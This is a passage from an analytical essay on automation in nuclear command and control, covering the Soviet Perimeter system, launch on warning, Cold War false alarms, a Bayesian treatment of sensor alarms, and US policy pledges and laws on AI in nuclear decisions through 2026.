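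The station would then form a launch order with unlock codes and transmit it through a buried antenna to rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. During a flight of about 30 minutes, they would pass over the missile fields and signal the nuclear missiles below to fire, without help from local crews. In the test, a rocket from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia relayed the order to a large missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

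To guard against accidents, Perimeter required several conditions to be met together, like the first rule in the table, and stayed switched off most of the time. If it were on for ten days in 40 years, its exposure would be 1/1,460 that of a system that was always on. But those ten days would be the most dangerous, and Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis. The conditions were also not independent, since an earthquake or a large accidental explosion might shake a seismic sensor and cut a cable at the same moment. That is presumably one reason designers wanted light and radiation sensors as well.

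Perimeter also had a crew, which Blair describes as a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest ran automatically. Valery Yarynich, the Soviet colonel assigned to perfect the system, which West Hawaii Today (2012) calls "partially automatic", described a larger role for the crew. He told Thompson (2009), who wrote about Perimeter for Wired, that once there were explosions and all communications had failed, the people in the bunker "can—I would like to underline can—launch".

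Human control over Perimeter depends on that "can". In Yarynich's account, the system gave the crew permission and the means to launch but left the decision to them, whereas in Blair's they were closer to a component of it. Thompson was skeptical of Yarynich's version, since the officer on duty would be alone underground with a checklist and every sign that the enemy had just destroyed his country. When asked, Yarynich could not say what he would do himself. That officer would be in a far worse position than the duty officer on the frigate, who could have looked out of a window. Still, soldiers have refused to follow checklists before, and one person hesitating for ten minutes might be enough to prevent a launch if the General Staff comes back on the line.

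Yarynich and others also told Thompson that the system was built to make Soviet leaders slower to launch. A leader who sees a warning of attack and expects to die within minutes is under enormous pressure to fire at once, even though the warning may be a false alarm. If retaliation will happen anyway, the leader can wait to find out whether the missiles are real. On this argument, automating retaliation protects the earlier and more dangerous human decision, whether to launch on a warning. The argument is good, but it works only if leaders trust the machine to fire when it should and never otherwise.

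### The trigger that needed nobody

Soviet engineers also designed a version with no crew in the decision. The best evidence about it comes from interviews with Soviet officers and engineers, who contradict one another. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) published the interviews, which a Pentagon contractor conducted as the Cold War ended.

Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told interviewers that he and his subordinates had designed a trigger that used seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or out of contact. His institute's director and the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and it was never built.

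Andrian Danilevich, a general who wrote much of the General Staff's strategic doctrine, agreed that the idea had been proposed but not adopted. He told Hines and colleagues that it was "very dangerous because it can cause accidental nuclear war". Yarynich told Thompson that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985.

But Korobushin himself told Hines and colleagues in December 1992 that an automatic system was in place, that light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger it, and that there was "no need for anyone to push a button". Asked about earthquakes, he said the system was off and would come on only in a crisis. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that at least one other witness also said the trigger had been deployed.

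The evidence that the project was rejected seems stronger. Surikov was reporting his own project's failure, which people seldom invent, and he named who approved it and who stopped it. Korobushin may have been describing the crewed system loosely, since almost everything in it after the first step was automatic. Even Danilevich made the command rockets sound fully automatic before agreeing, later in the same interview, that someone had to push a button. But the question is still open, because Korobushin had been responsible for control systems in the Soviet missile forces and was well placed to know, and because the records of his and Surikov's interviews are based on notes.

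If the majority is right, this is the best single piece of evidence for the skeptics. The military feared decapitation and had a working design, with civilian approval, for a system that would let sensors start a nuclear war. Senior officers objected that it might go off by accident, and the military rejected it. The rejection was narrow, because the same officers accepted a system in which machines did everything except the last step, and the person taking that step could not check the sensors against anything else.

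Danilevich gave another reason the fully automatic version was unnecessary. By the time of the interview, the Soviet Union had mobile missiles and submarines that an enemy could hardly destroy, and planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to inflict unacceptable damage. Better warning also gave leaders time to gather. The pressure to automate depends on how vulnerable a state believes its forces and leaders are. This fits Horowitz's distinction between secure and insecure nuclear powers, as does North Korea's 2022 law, which provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacks the country's command system.

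Danilevich also believed that the United States had built such a system first. The Americans did have rockets that could broadcast a launch order, but his interviewer pointed out that someone had to push a button to send one up. Each side had some reason to suspect that the other was more automated than it really was. Perimeter is apparently still in use. In an interview reported by the blog Russian Defense Policy, Viktor Yesin, a retired general of the Russian missile forces, described it as functioning and "even improved".

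### An American dead hand?

In August 2019, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build its own "dead hand", an AI-based system with responses chosen in advance that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" fast enough to keep up with an attack. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published by War on the Rocks, they argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shrinking the time between warning and impact and might leave a president no time to decide.

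Despite the name, this would delegate more than Perimeter did. Perimeter was to act after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, which is about as unambiguous as anything a sensor can measure. A system meant to beat a fast attack would have to act on a prediction that warheads were coming, while the president was still alive and could be asked. Choosing responses in advance keeps the president formally in charge, but the software would determine whether the situation they were chosen for had arrived.

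Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea the next month. According to Breaking Defense, he told a conference at Georgetown University that nobody was a stronger proponent of AI in the Department of Defense than he was, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he paused. He called it "the ultimate human decision". His objection carries more weight than one from a critic of military AI, because his job was to spread the technology. It was still one general's opinion, and his center did not run the nuclear forces.

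*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) makes another argument for automation, separate from speed: AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An opponent may doubt that a president would sacrifice New York to defend a distant ally. That doubt matters less if a machine will carry out the threat and the president can't call it off. Horowitz also doubts that leaders would give up that control, but the two views are compatible because a tactic can be effective and still too frightening to use. The tactic also works only if the opponent knows about the machine, so Perimeter, which the Soviet Union kept secret, could not have deterred Washington.

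US Strategic Command, which plans nuclear strikes and would carry them out, has sided with Shanahan. General Anthony Cotton, its commander at the time, said in October 2024 that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". He kept that position in his March 2025 statement to Congress, which said the command would use AI to help people decide faster but keep it subordinate to human authority. There are also political pledges to the same effect, but Cotton was speaking for the organization that would have to use the system.

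His position rules out a dead hand but allows many other uses of AI, so discussion has moved to how AI should enter nuclear command and control. In *IST at STRATCOM*, Cortino (2026) describes how a team from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, went to STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium that summer to discuss its research on this question with practitioners. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) points out that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how information is processed, verified and presented.

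All of that is compatible with a person giving every launch order. It would also put AI between the sensors and a president who may have only minutes to decide and no independent way to check whether the missiles on the screen are real.

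## Does launch on warning already hand the decision to early-warning systems?

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads land. A president still has to give the order, so no machine has the authority to fire. But if the sensors' report leaves the president little real choice, the president has formal control over the launch but little effective control, the same separation that occurred on the frigate.

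Launch on warning exists because missiles in fixed silos are easy to find and destroy. If they can launch before the enemy's warheads arrive, the enemy gains little by aiming at them. The National Security Archive (2019) records that the science adviser Richard Garwin saw the policy as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration official, attacked it in the Washington Post. American officials have disliked the name and prefer "launch under attack", which suggests firmer evidence that the attack is real but does not allow more time to decide. Warrior Maven cites a 1999 press conference at which Robert Bell, a White House defense official, said the United States had no launch-on-warning strategy and never had.

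### From detection to launch

Most of the timings come from two accounts of the American procedure: Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) and Knight-Boyle's study for the Federation of American Scientists, *All the King's Weapons* (2025).

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines | Almost at once |
| Warning crews say whether North America is under attack | Within 3 minutes of the first reports |
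| The head of Strategic Command briefs the president | As little as 30 seconds |
| The president decides | 6 minutes or less |
| The Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Minuteman crews fire | 1 to 2 minutes after receiving the order |

Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after that.

A missile from a submarine near the American coast can arrive in about 15 minutes. The first assessment takes three minutes, and sending and carrying out the order takes five. That leaves about seven minutes for someone to reach the president, connect the advisers, explain the options and get an answer.

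Missiles from the other side of the world take about 30 minutes to arrive, so the same subtraction leaves 22. But Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best to decide, because finding out whether the attack is real uses up much of the half hour. Ground radars, for example, may not detect an intercontinental missile until about ten minutes after launch.

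The pressure begins with officers well below the president. War on the Rocks describes a warning officer trained to evaluate and report a warning in less than two minutes, even if he has private doubts.

### Is the president free to wait?

Blair thought this timetable largely determined the decision in advance. He called this "jamming" the president. Officers at each level follow checklists, everyone on the call expects an order to retaliate, and the president, who has probably rehearsed least, has to choose from a prepared list within minutes. Blair quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who described the system as "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair said that in exercises and real incidents, key advisers often failed to join the call in time. Sometimes none of them joined in time, which left the president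 alone with the head of Strategic Command, whose job on the call is to explain the strike options.

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) is a study that Congress requested and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, produced. It draws on interviews with 33 experts and two exercises. The researchers wrote that a president "always has the option not to employ nuclear weapons" and can keep gathering information. They advised keeping the ability to fire quickly because it complicates an enemy's planning. But they conceded that short deadlines could raise the risk of miscalculation, and they wanted conference procedures that would not push a president toward a decision.

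If the United States waited, it might lose as many as 400 missiles in their silos, but deterrence would survive because submarines at sea could still strike back later. Blair accepted this, and he wanted to abolish both the silo missiles and launch on warning because he thought submarines could wait months for orders. He worried mainly that an attack might also destroy the command system that gives submarines their orders.

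The two sides agree that a president is allowed to wait, but disagree about whether a president under that much pressure would. Blair's evidence comes from exercises and from officers who knew the system, and no American president has faced the choice. Even a president who resisted the pressure would be deciding only how to respond, because the officers reading the sensors would already have told him whether an attack was under way. The false alarms show how those officers behaved when the sensors or computers were wrong.

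### November 1979 and June 1980

On November 9, 1979, shortly before 9 a.m., screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning command, showed a massive Soviet attack. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and a backup command post in Maryland, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Minuteman crews received a preliminary warning. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would run a nuclear war, although the president was not aboard.

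The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow put a simulated attack on the live display, and that NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure. This corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwards the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Jimmy Carter. According to Brown, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command saw within a minute that something was wrong, because NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way while the radars and satellites were working normally and showed none. The officers could compare the two because some sensor data reached them directly, without passing through NORAD's computer. In under six minutes, a conference of senior officers, one level below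 the conference that would have included the president, judged the attack false.

Brown was pleased that the system had left people able to "override computer mistakes". He was also reassuring a president, and his timings may make the system look better than it was. His account is hard to reconcile with a later National Security Archive posting, which reports that, eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way.

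On June 3, 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused NORAD to send false warnings of a missile attack. NORAD's computer constantly sent command posts messages reporting how many missiles it had detected, normally "000". The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so command posts saw reports of two incoming missiles, then none, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Officers had good reason to doubt the warnings because the numbers made no sense as an attack and differed between command posts. When they checked the raw sensor data, they found no missiles.

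Another false warning came three days later. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers handled it without a threat conference, although some bomber crews again started their engines. Real launches could also trigger the procedure. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) described a case from that March, when a Soviet missile was launched near the Kuril Islands and its possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

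One of these alarms nearly reached Carter, according to the account his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, gave to Robert Gates, later secretary of defense. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

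The Archive dated this call to November 1979, but a 3 a.m. call does not fit an alarm that began shortly before nine. The early morning of June 3, 1980 fits better, although the exercise tapes Brzezinski mentioned belong to the earlier alarm, so he or Gates may have merged the two. Either way, Brzezinski was already convinced that the United States had to hit back. He told Blair years later that his biggest worry had been how to persuade a groggy president that the attack was real. This is the best evidence for Blair's view of what happens near the top, because the one civilian between the alarm and the president was preparing to argue for a launch, although he asked for confirmation first.

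### Oko and the alarm of 1983

The Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), had a poor record before they raised a serious alarm. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, found that only seven of the 13 launched between 1972 and 1979 worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and these charges destroyed 11 of the first 31. The software also had faults. The military nevertheless put Oko on combat duty in 1982, which counts against the skeptics' fourth premise, that armed forces do not field what they cannot rely on.

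Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Oko reported one American launch, then others, up to five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out the likely cause of this false alarm. To prevent such errors, the designers had the satellites view the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would show up against black space and the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But at that angle, high clouds could reflect sunlight toward a satellite when it lined up with the sun and the missile fields near the autumn equinox. In his history, Podvig blames the software for failing to handle such reflections.

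Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that had to validate Oko's warnings, decided in less than five minutes that this one was false. He had learned that an American attack would be massive, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. He also knew that the system had flaws, and spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. In that account, the alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff. Forden and colleagues think this is possible because Petrov remembered the staff calling him for information. If so, Petrov was advising people who had already seen the warning, and others could also have stopped it from leading to a launch.

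It is also unclear how close the Soviet Union was to firing. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, argues that the Soviet Union never made launch on warning its main plan. Its satellites could not see submarine launches, and its radar coverage had gaps. Commanders expected hours or days of rising tension before a nuclear war, which would give them time to protect their forces, and they thought enough weapons would survive a small strike to retaliate. They wanted the warning system to detect a massive attack, and it had reported only five missiles. But Forden thinks that if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have fired by mistake.

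Petrov believed that the investigators who questioned him afterwards tried to make him the scapegoat. Punishing an officer for doubting a machine makes the next officer less likely to doubt it.

### The Norwegian rocket

The alarm that went furthest up the chain of command was caused by a real rocket. Norwegian and American scientists launched it from an island off Norway on January 25, 1995, to study the northern lights. To Russian radar crews, its path resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile that could explode at high altitude and blind their radars before a larger attack.

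The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who announced the next day that he had used his "little black case", the Russian nuclear briefcase, for the first time. He and his commanders had followed the rocket's whole flight. The rocket was flying away from Russia, and Forden argues that Yeltsin's display must also have shown no launches from the American missile fields, which Russian satellites were still monitoring around the clock. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) reports that officials soon recognized the mistake and stood down, and quotes a former CIA official who called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age.

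Others disagree. BBC's *Somebody perhaps decided to test us* (2026) reports that Podvig rates the incident three out of ten for seriousness and suspects officials may have staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin a day later. Vladimir Dvorkin, a Russian nuclear expert, saw no danger at all. According to the Nuclear Museum, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress there had been some kind of alert but "not a full strategic alert". The doubters seem to have the better case, because relations were good, a single rocket would be a strange way to begin a war, and the satellites were working.

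### How much is an alarm worth?

These officers were all estimating the chance that an attack was real, given that a machine had reported one. Bayes's rule shows how to calculate that chance. The figures that follow are hypothetical.

Suppose a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the periods considered. Let the prior chance of attack, before any alarm, be 1 in 100,000 for each period. If a period is a day, that means one attack in about 274 years and a false alarm every three years or so. The chance that an alarm is real is

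(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 1 percent.

Ten million such days would include 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms on the other days. So only 99 of about 10,100 alarms would be real, even though the sensor is rarely wrong.

If a crisis has already raised the chance of attack to 5 percent, an alarm from the same sensor raises it to 98 percent.

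Adding a second sensor with the same error rates makes alarms much more reliable if the two sensors fail independently. In quiet times, the second sensor would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only about ten of the 10,000 false ones, so an alarm from both would be real about 91 percent of the time. This is why the American system compares infrared satellites with radars. They work on different physical principles, so clouds that dazzle the satellites don't affect the radars.

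| Prior chance of attack | One sensor alarms | Both alarm | One alarms, the other is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 98% | More than 99.9% | 34% |

The value of a second sensor depends almost entirely on its independence from the first. If one false alarm in ten fooled both sensors, as a single forged message could fool the launch checks, they would agree on about 1,000 false alarms instead of ten, and the chance that a double alarm is real would fall from 91 percent to about 9. A second screen adds no evidence if both screens show the output of one computer. In 1979, several command posts displayed the same false attack because NORAD's computer had sent it to all of them, so an officer who treated each screen as separate confirmation would have been badly misled.

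AI could weaken the independence of satellite and radar warnings in a less visible way. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people normally do not know how an AI system reaches its conclusions. If one model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, its users could not easily tell whether two agreeing reports were separate evidence or the same mistake made twice.

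The table's last column is the most worrying. In quiet times, if a second sensor detects nothing, the alarm is almost certainly false, much as in 1979 and 1980. In a severe crisis, the chance that the attack is real is still about one in three even when the second sensor detects nothing, and a president might well not dare to wait.

### A safeguard or a thin margin?

Brown thought the alarms proved the value of having people in the system. In a 1980 memo reported by Time, he warned Carter to expect more misleading signals from the automated parts of the system but promised "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, drew nearly the opposite lesson. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals when the real fault lay in the command system's design, and that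 the same alarms might have had much worse consequences during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

People did stop these alarms, but not always by using judgment that a machine lacks. In 1979 and 1980 they compared a display with the sensors behind it, which a fairly simple program could have done. In 1979 an automatic trigger would have fired if it had been connected to NORAD's display, but not if it had been connected to the satellites and radars. Petrov, however, stopped an alarm that would have fired a trigger connected to Oko. He did so by considering what an American government would plausibly do, which nobody had programmed into Oko. His is the strongest case for keeping a person in the decision, although he said he was partly guessing.

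The record is also short. A safeguard that failed one time in ten would still have about a 66 percent chance of working in all four alarms. There were many more alarms than these four. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. The additional alarms support Brown, since they all ended safely, but the evidence comes mostly from quiet times. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that tensions were low in 1979, so officers were skeptical from the beginning. Tensions were high in 1983, but the two sides were not fighting.

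The false alarms could have escalated a conflict even without a launch. American fighters, bombers and command aircraft moved in response to them, and the Soviet Union might have noticed. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw an American alert might raise their own, setting off a chain reaction. An official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Such a chain reaction would work the same way as a flash war, except that people would slow each step.

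The evidence supports the skeptics on formal authority. Both superpowers had faulty warning machines, and neither is known to have let them launch anything on warning alone. The evidence on effective control is less reassuring. Podvig observes in his history that there is so little time that procedures for assessing a warning and deciding how to respond have to be "almost automatic", and in a crisis a president would have few grounds for overruling them.

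### Where the three largest powers stand

The United States keeps the option of launching on warning. Knight-Boyle finds that the launch system works much as it did when planners built it to answer a surprise Soviet attack, and that it still relies on launch on warning. Politicians of both parties have been uneasy about this. The National Security Archive notes that George W. Bush, as a candidate in 2000, called quick launch an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation". Barack Obama later told the Pentagon to rely on it less, but according to Blair, exercises continued to feature the same pressure on the president.

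Alarms may also reach presidents more often now. Blair wrote that none of the Cold War scares led anyone to notify the president, but that in the decade before 2018 officers repeatedly did so over ambiguous threats because missile programs were spreading in Asia. Knight-Boyle adds two newer causes of doubt: sensors cannot tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one, and crews cannot predict a hypersonic glider's target because it can change course.

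Under Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies is one of the conditions that could lead to nuclear use. This permits launch on warning but does not require it. In 2003, Podvig expected that Russia's warning network would never recover, but Russia has since built new radars and launched new satellites.

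China long planned to absorb a nuclear strike and answer later, which made fast warning less important. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military describes a move toward what China calls an early-warning counterstrike, in which it would launch after a warning but before the enemy's warheads explode. A state new to this posture has less experience of how its sensors fail.

### Interception in seconds

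Missile defense could leave people even less time. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on the shield now called Golden Dome, including interceptors in orbit that would destroy missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are burning. A solid-fueled intercontinental missile burns for about three minutes. Suppose satellites need about 45 seconds to detect it and estimate its course, and an interceptor needs about 100 seconds to reach it. That would leave about 35 seconds for a decision. Nobody could brief a president in that time, and a duty officer could do little more than let the system act, as on the frigate.

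The checks that ended the American false alarms would come too late for a defense that must hit a missile during its boost phase. In 1979, officers needed almost six minutes to be sure there was no attack, about twice as long as such a missile burns. Ground radars usually would not detect the missile while it was still burning, so the defense would have to act on data from infrared satellites alone.

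Congress faced this problem in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan proposed a similar shield. A 1987 defense act barred work on command systems that would let boost-phase defenses open fire without an affirmative decision by a person at an appropriate level of authority. That wording seems to let a person decide just once, by switching the system on at the start of a crisis, much as a warship's crew does with its air defenses.

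The case for delegating is stronger for interceptors than for a nuclear launch, because a mistake usually does less harm. An interceptor fired at sunlight on clouds would hit nothing. But the rocket in 1995 was real, and so are the satellite launches and missile tests that warning crews look at every day. If an American interceptor destroyed a Russian or Chinese rocket on its way to orbit, the United States would have unintentionally attacked another nuclear power's property, perhaps over that country's own territory. In a crisis, that country's government might think the United States was starting an attempt to disarm it.

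## Do civilian control and political pledges bind the decision to people?

The skeptics' third premise is that civilian leaders reserve the decision to start or widen a war. The US Constitution divides that decision between civilian institutions. Congress declares and funds wars, and the president commands the armed forces. No general or admiral has the legal right to begin a war, so none can delegate that right to software.

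### Who may order a war

In practice, a president can start a war without waiting for Congress. The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over Richard Nixon's veto in 1973, requires the president to report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to withdraw them within 60 days, or 90 in some circumstances, unless Congress approves. Presidents of both parties have disputed parts of it. Justice Department lawyers have long held that a president may order attacks without Congress's approval if they serve an important national interest and fall short of a full war. A flash war could end before the 48-hour deadline for the first report.

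The president alone may order the use of nuclear weapons. No law requires the defense secretary, the vice president or any officer to agree, and the Pentagon's identity check confirms only who is giving the order. Officers must refuse an unlawful order, and General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would tell the president if an order was illegal. But military lawyers review the prepared options in advance, so an officer with a minute or two to act would have little reason to call one unlawful. Since 2016, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed requiring a declaration of war before a president could use nuclear weapons first, but Congress has not passed their bill.

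The president's sole authority to order a launch supports the skeptics' case, because only the president could hand that decision to a machine, and doing so would mean giving up a power nobody else has. It also means the president could act on an AI system's mistake about an attack without anyone else's agreement.

People lower in the chain of command have sometimes provided a check that the law does not. In Nixon's last weeks in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to consult him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. He had no legal veto, but the delay might have been enough to stop such an order. An automated link in the chain would have passed it on without that delay.

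### Orders given in advance

Civilians can't approve every shot, so they control most uses of force through rules of engagement, which set out when and against whom forces may fire. Under the standing American rules, a unit's commander always has an "inherent right and obligation" to defend it against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack, and the commander on the spot has to judge whether it exists.

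On August 19, 1981, two US Navy fighters shot down two Libyan jets over the Gulf of Sidra after one of the Libyans fired at them. President Ronald Reagan had approved the naval exercise beforehand, but he was asleep in California during the fight, and his aides waited several hours to wake him. Civilian control had worked as intended, but the president still learned of the fight only afterwards.

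The Cuban missile crisis shows how a local decision can escalate a conflict and how a leader can stop the escalation. On October 27, 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. A few days earlier, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that if this happened, American aircraft would attack the missile site responsible. When it did happen, Kennedy held the attack back, and the crisis began to ease the next day. If the reprisal had been automatic, it would have gone ahead as agreed.

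A warship's automatic mode puts the right of self-defense into software, replacing a judgment about hostile intent with sensor measurements such as speed, height and heading. A captain needs only the authority to defend the ship to switch it on, yet doing so could start a war by mistake. The rule that nobody can delegate authority they do not hold therefore offers no protection here. Civilians can reduce the danger by keeping ships farther apart or ordering crews to leave automatic modes off, but only if they foresee the situation.

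### When civilians want more automation

The third premise also assumes that civilians are at least as cautious as officers. In the Soviet case, the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry approved the fully automatic trigger and, by the better-supported account, a marshal rejected it. In the United States, President Eisenhower, a civilian and former general, ordered predelegation himself.

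Civilians are pressing for speed today as well. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and orders a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy, issued that January, includes the phrase "speed wins" and treats slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Neither document concerns nuclear launch. But the public arguments against giving AI that decision came from two generals, Shanahan and Cotton, and civilian control would not have let them overrule a president who disagreed.

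The June order also requires that no company be able to disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, link this to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, thinks the dispute left open who may set such limits: the company, the executive branch through its own reading of the law, the courts or Congress.

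Horowitz sees more continuity than change in the order, which makes commanders responsible for how their forces use AI, as experts from both parties had long recommended. He has doubts about enforcement because accountability works only if the people in charge respect checks on their power, and concern is growing that parts of the administration may not feel bound by rules Congress sets.

Senator Elissa Slotkin has argued for a limit that would apply no matter who is in charge. Her March 2026 bill would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from her office, justifies the ban on the grounds that some command decisions should stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". Unlike most of the skeptics' case, this argument does not weaken as machines become more reliable.

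### What governments have promised

Governments began making explicit pledges about AI and nuclear weapons in 2022. That June, Britain promised in a defense AI policy that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". In July, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The US Nuclear Posture Review of October committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use.

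The word "informing" extends the promise to the work of warning crews, who inform the president's decision when they report whether an attack is under way. The promise therefore covers part of the process in which the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose. A promise about the decision alone would allow software to do all the assessment, as long as a person then gave the order.

The Biden administration turned the American promise into an internal rule on October 24, 2024. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes a framework released with National Security Memorandum 25, Biden's order on AI in national security. The framework barred agencies from using AI to remove people from any step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Agencies could request waivers of some other requirements, but not this one.

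Three weeks later, on November 16, Biden met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Lima. According to the White House account, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Liang, citing Bloomberg, calls this a renewed commitment to the human-in-the-loop principle, but the wording is narrower than the American framework's because it covers only the decision, not the warnings and advice that go into it. Still, it was a notable step for China, which had not joined the Western pledge of 2022.

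Congress put a version into law that December. Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from Encode, an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, describes it as the first US law on AI in nuclear weapons systems and says it leaves room for AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final authorization. The section's legal force is modest, because it is a statement of policy that says "should" and carries no penalty, and an agency could dispute what compromises a safeguard.

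| Commitment | What people must control | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, July 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | Political promise |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, for the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use | Policy that a later administration can replace |
| US framework, October 2024 | The same | Rescinded in June 2026 |
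| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| US defense act for fiscal 2025 | Actions that carry out the president's decision | Law, as a statement of policy |
| Senate committee text, June 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | Not law as of late October 2026 |

### Did the American rule survive 2026?

The order of June 5, 2026 "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it. The memorandum called for the framework, the White House released the two together, and Liang calls the framework a subsidiary document. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a privacy advocacy group, also treats the new order as a replacement that lacks a comparable list of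 prohibited uses.

Repealing a broader policy therefore removed the clearest and strictest American version of the ban on taking people out of nuclear decisions, apparently as a side effect. The public text of the new order does not mention nuclear weapons or permit an automatic launch. The order also called for a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due by September 3, 2026. Either could restore the ban, though the public might never know if the annex did.

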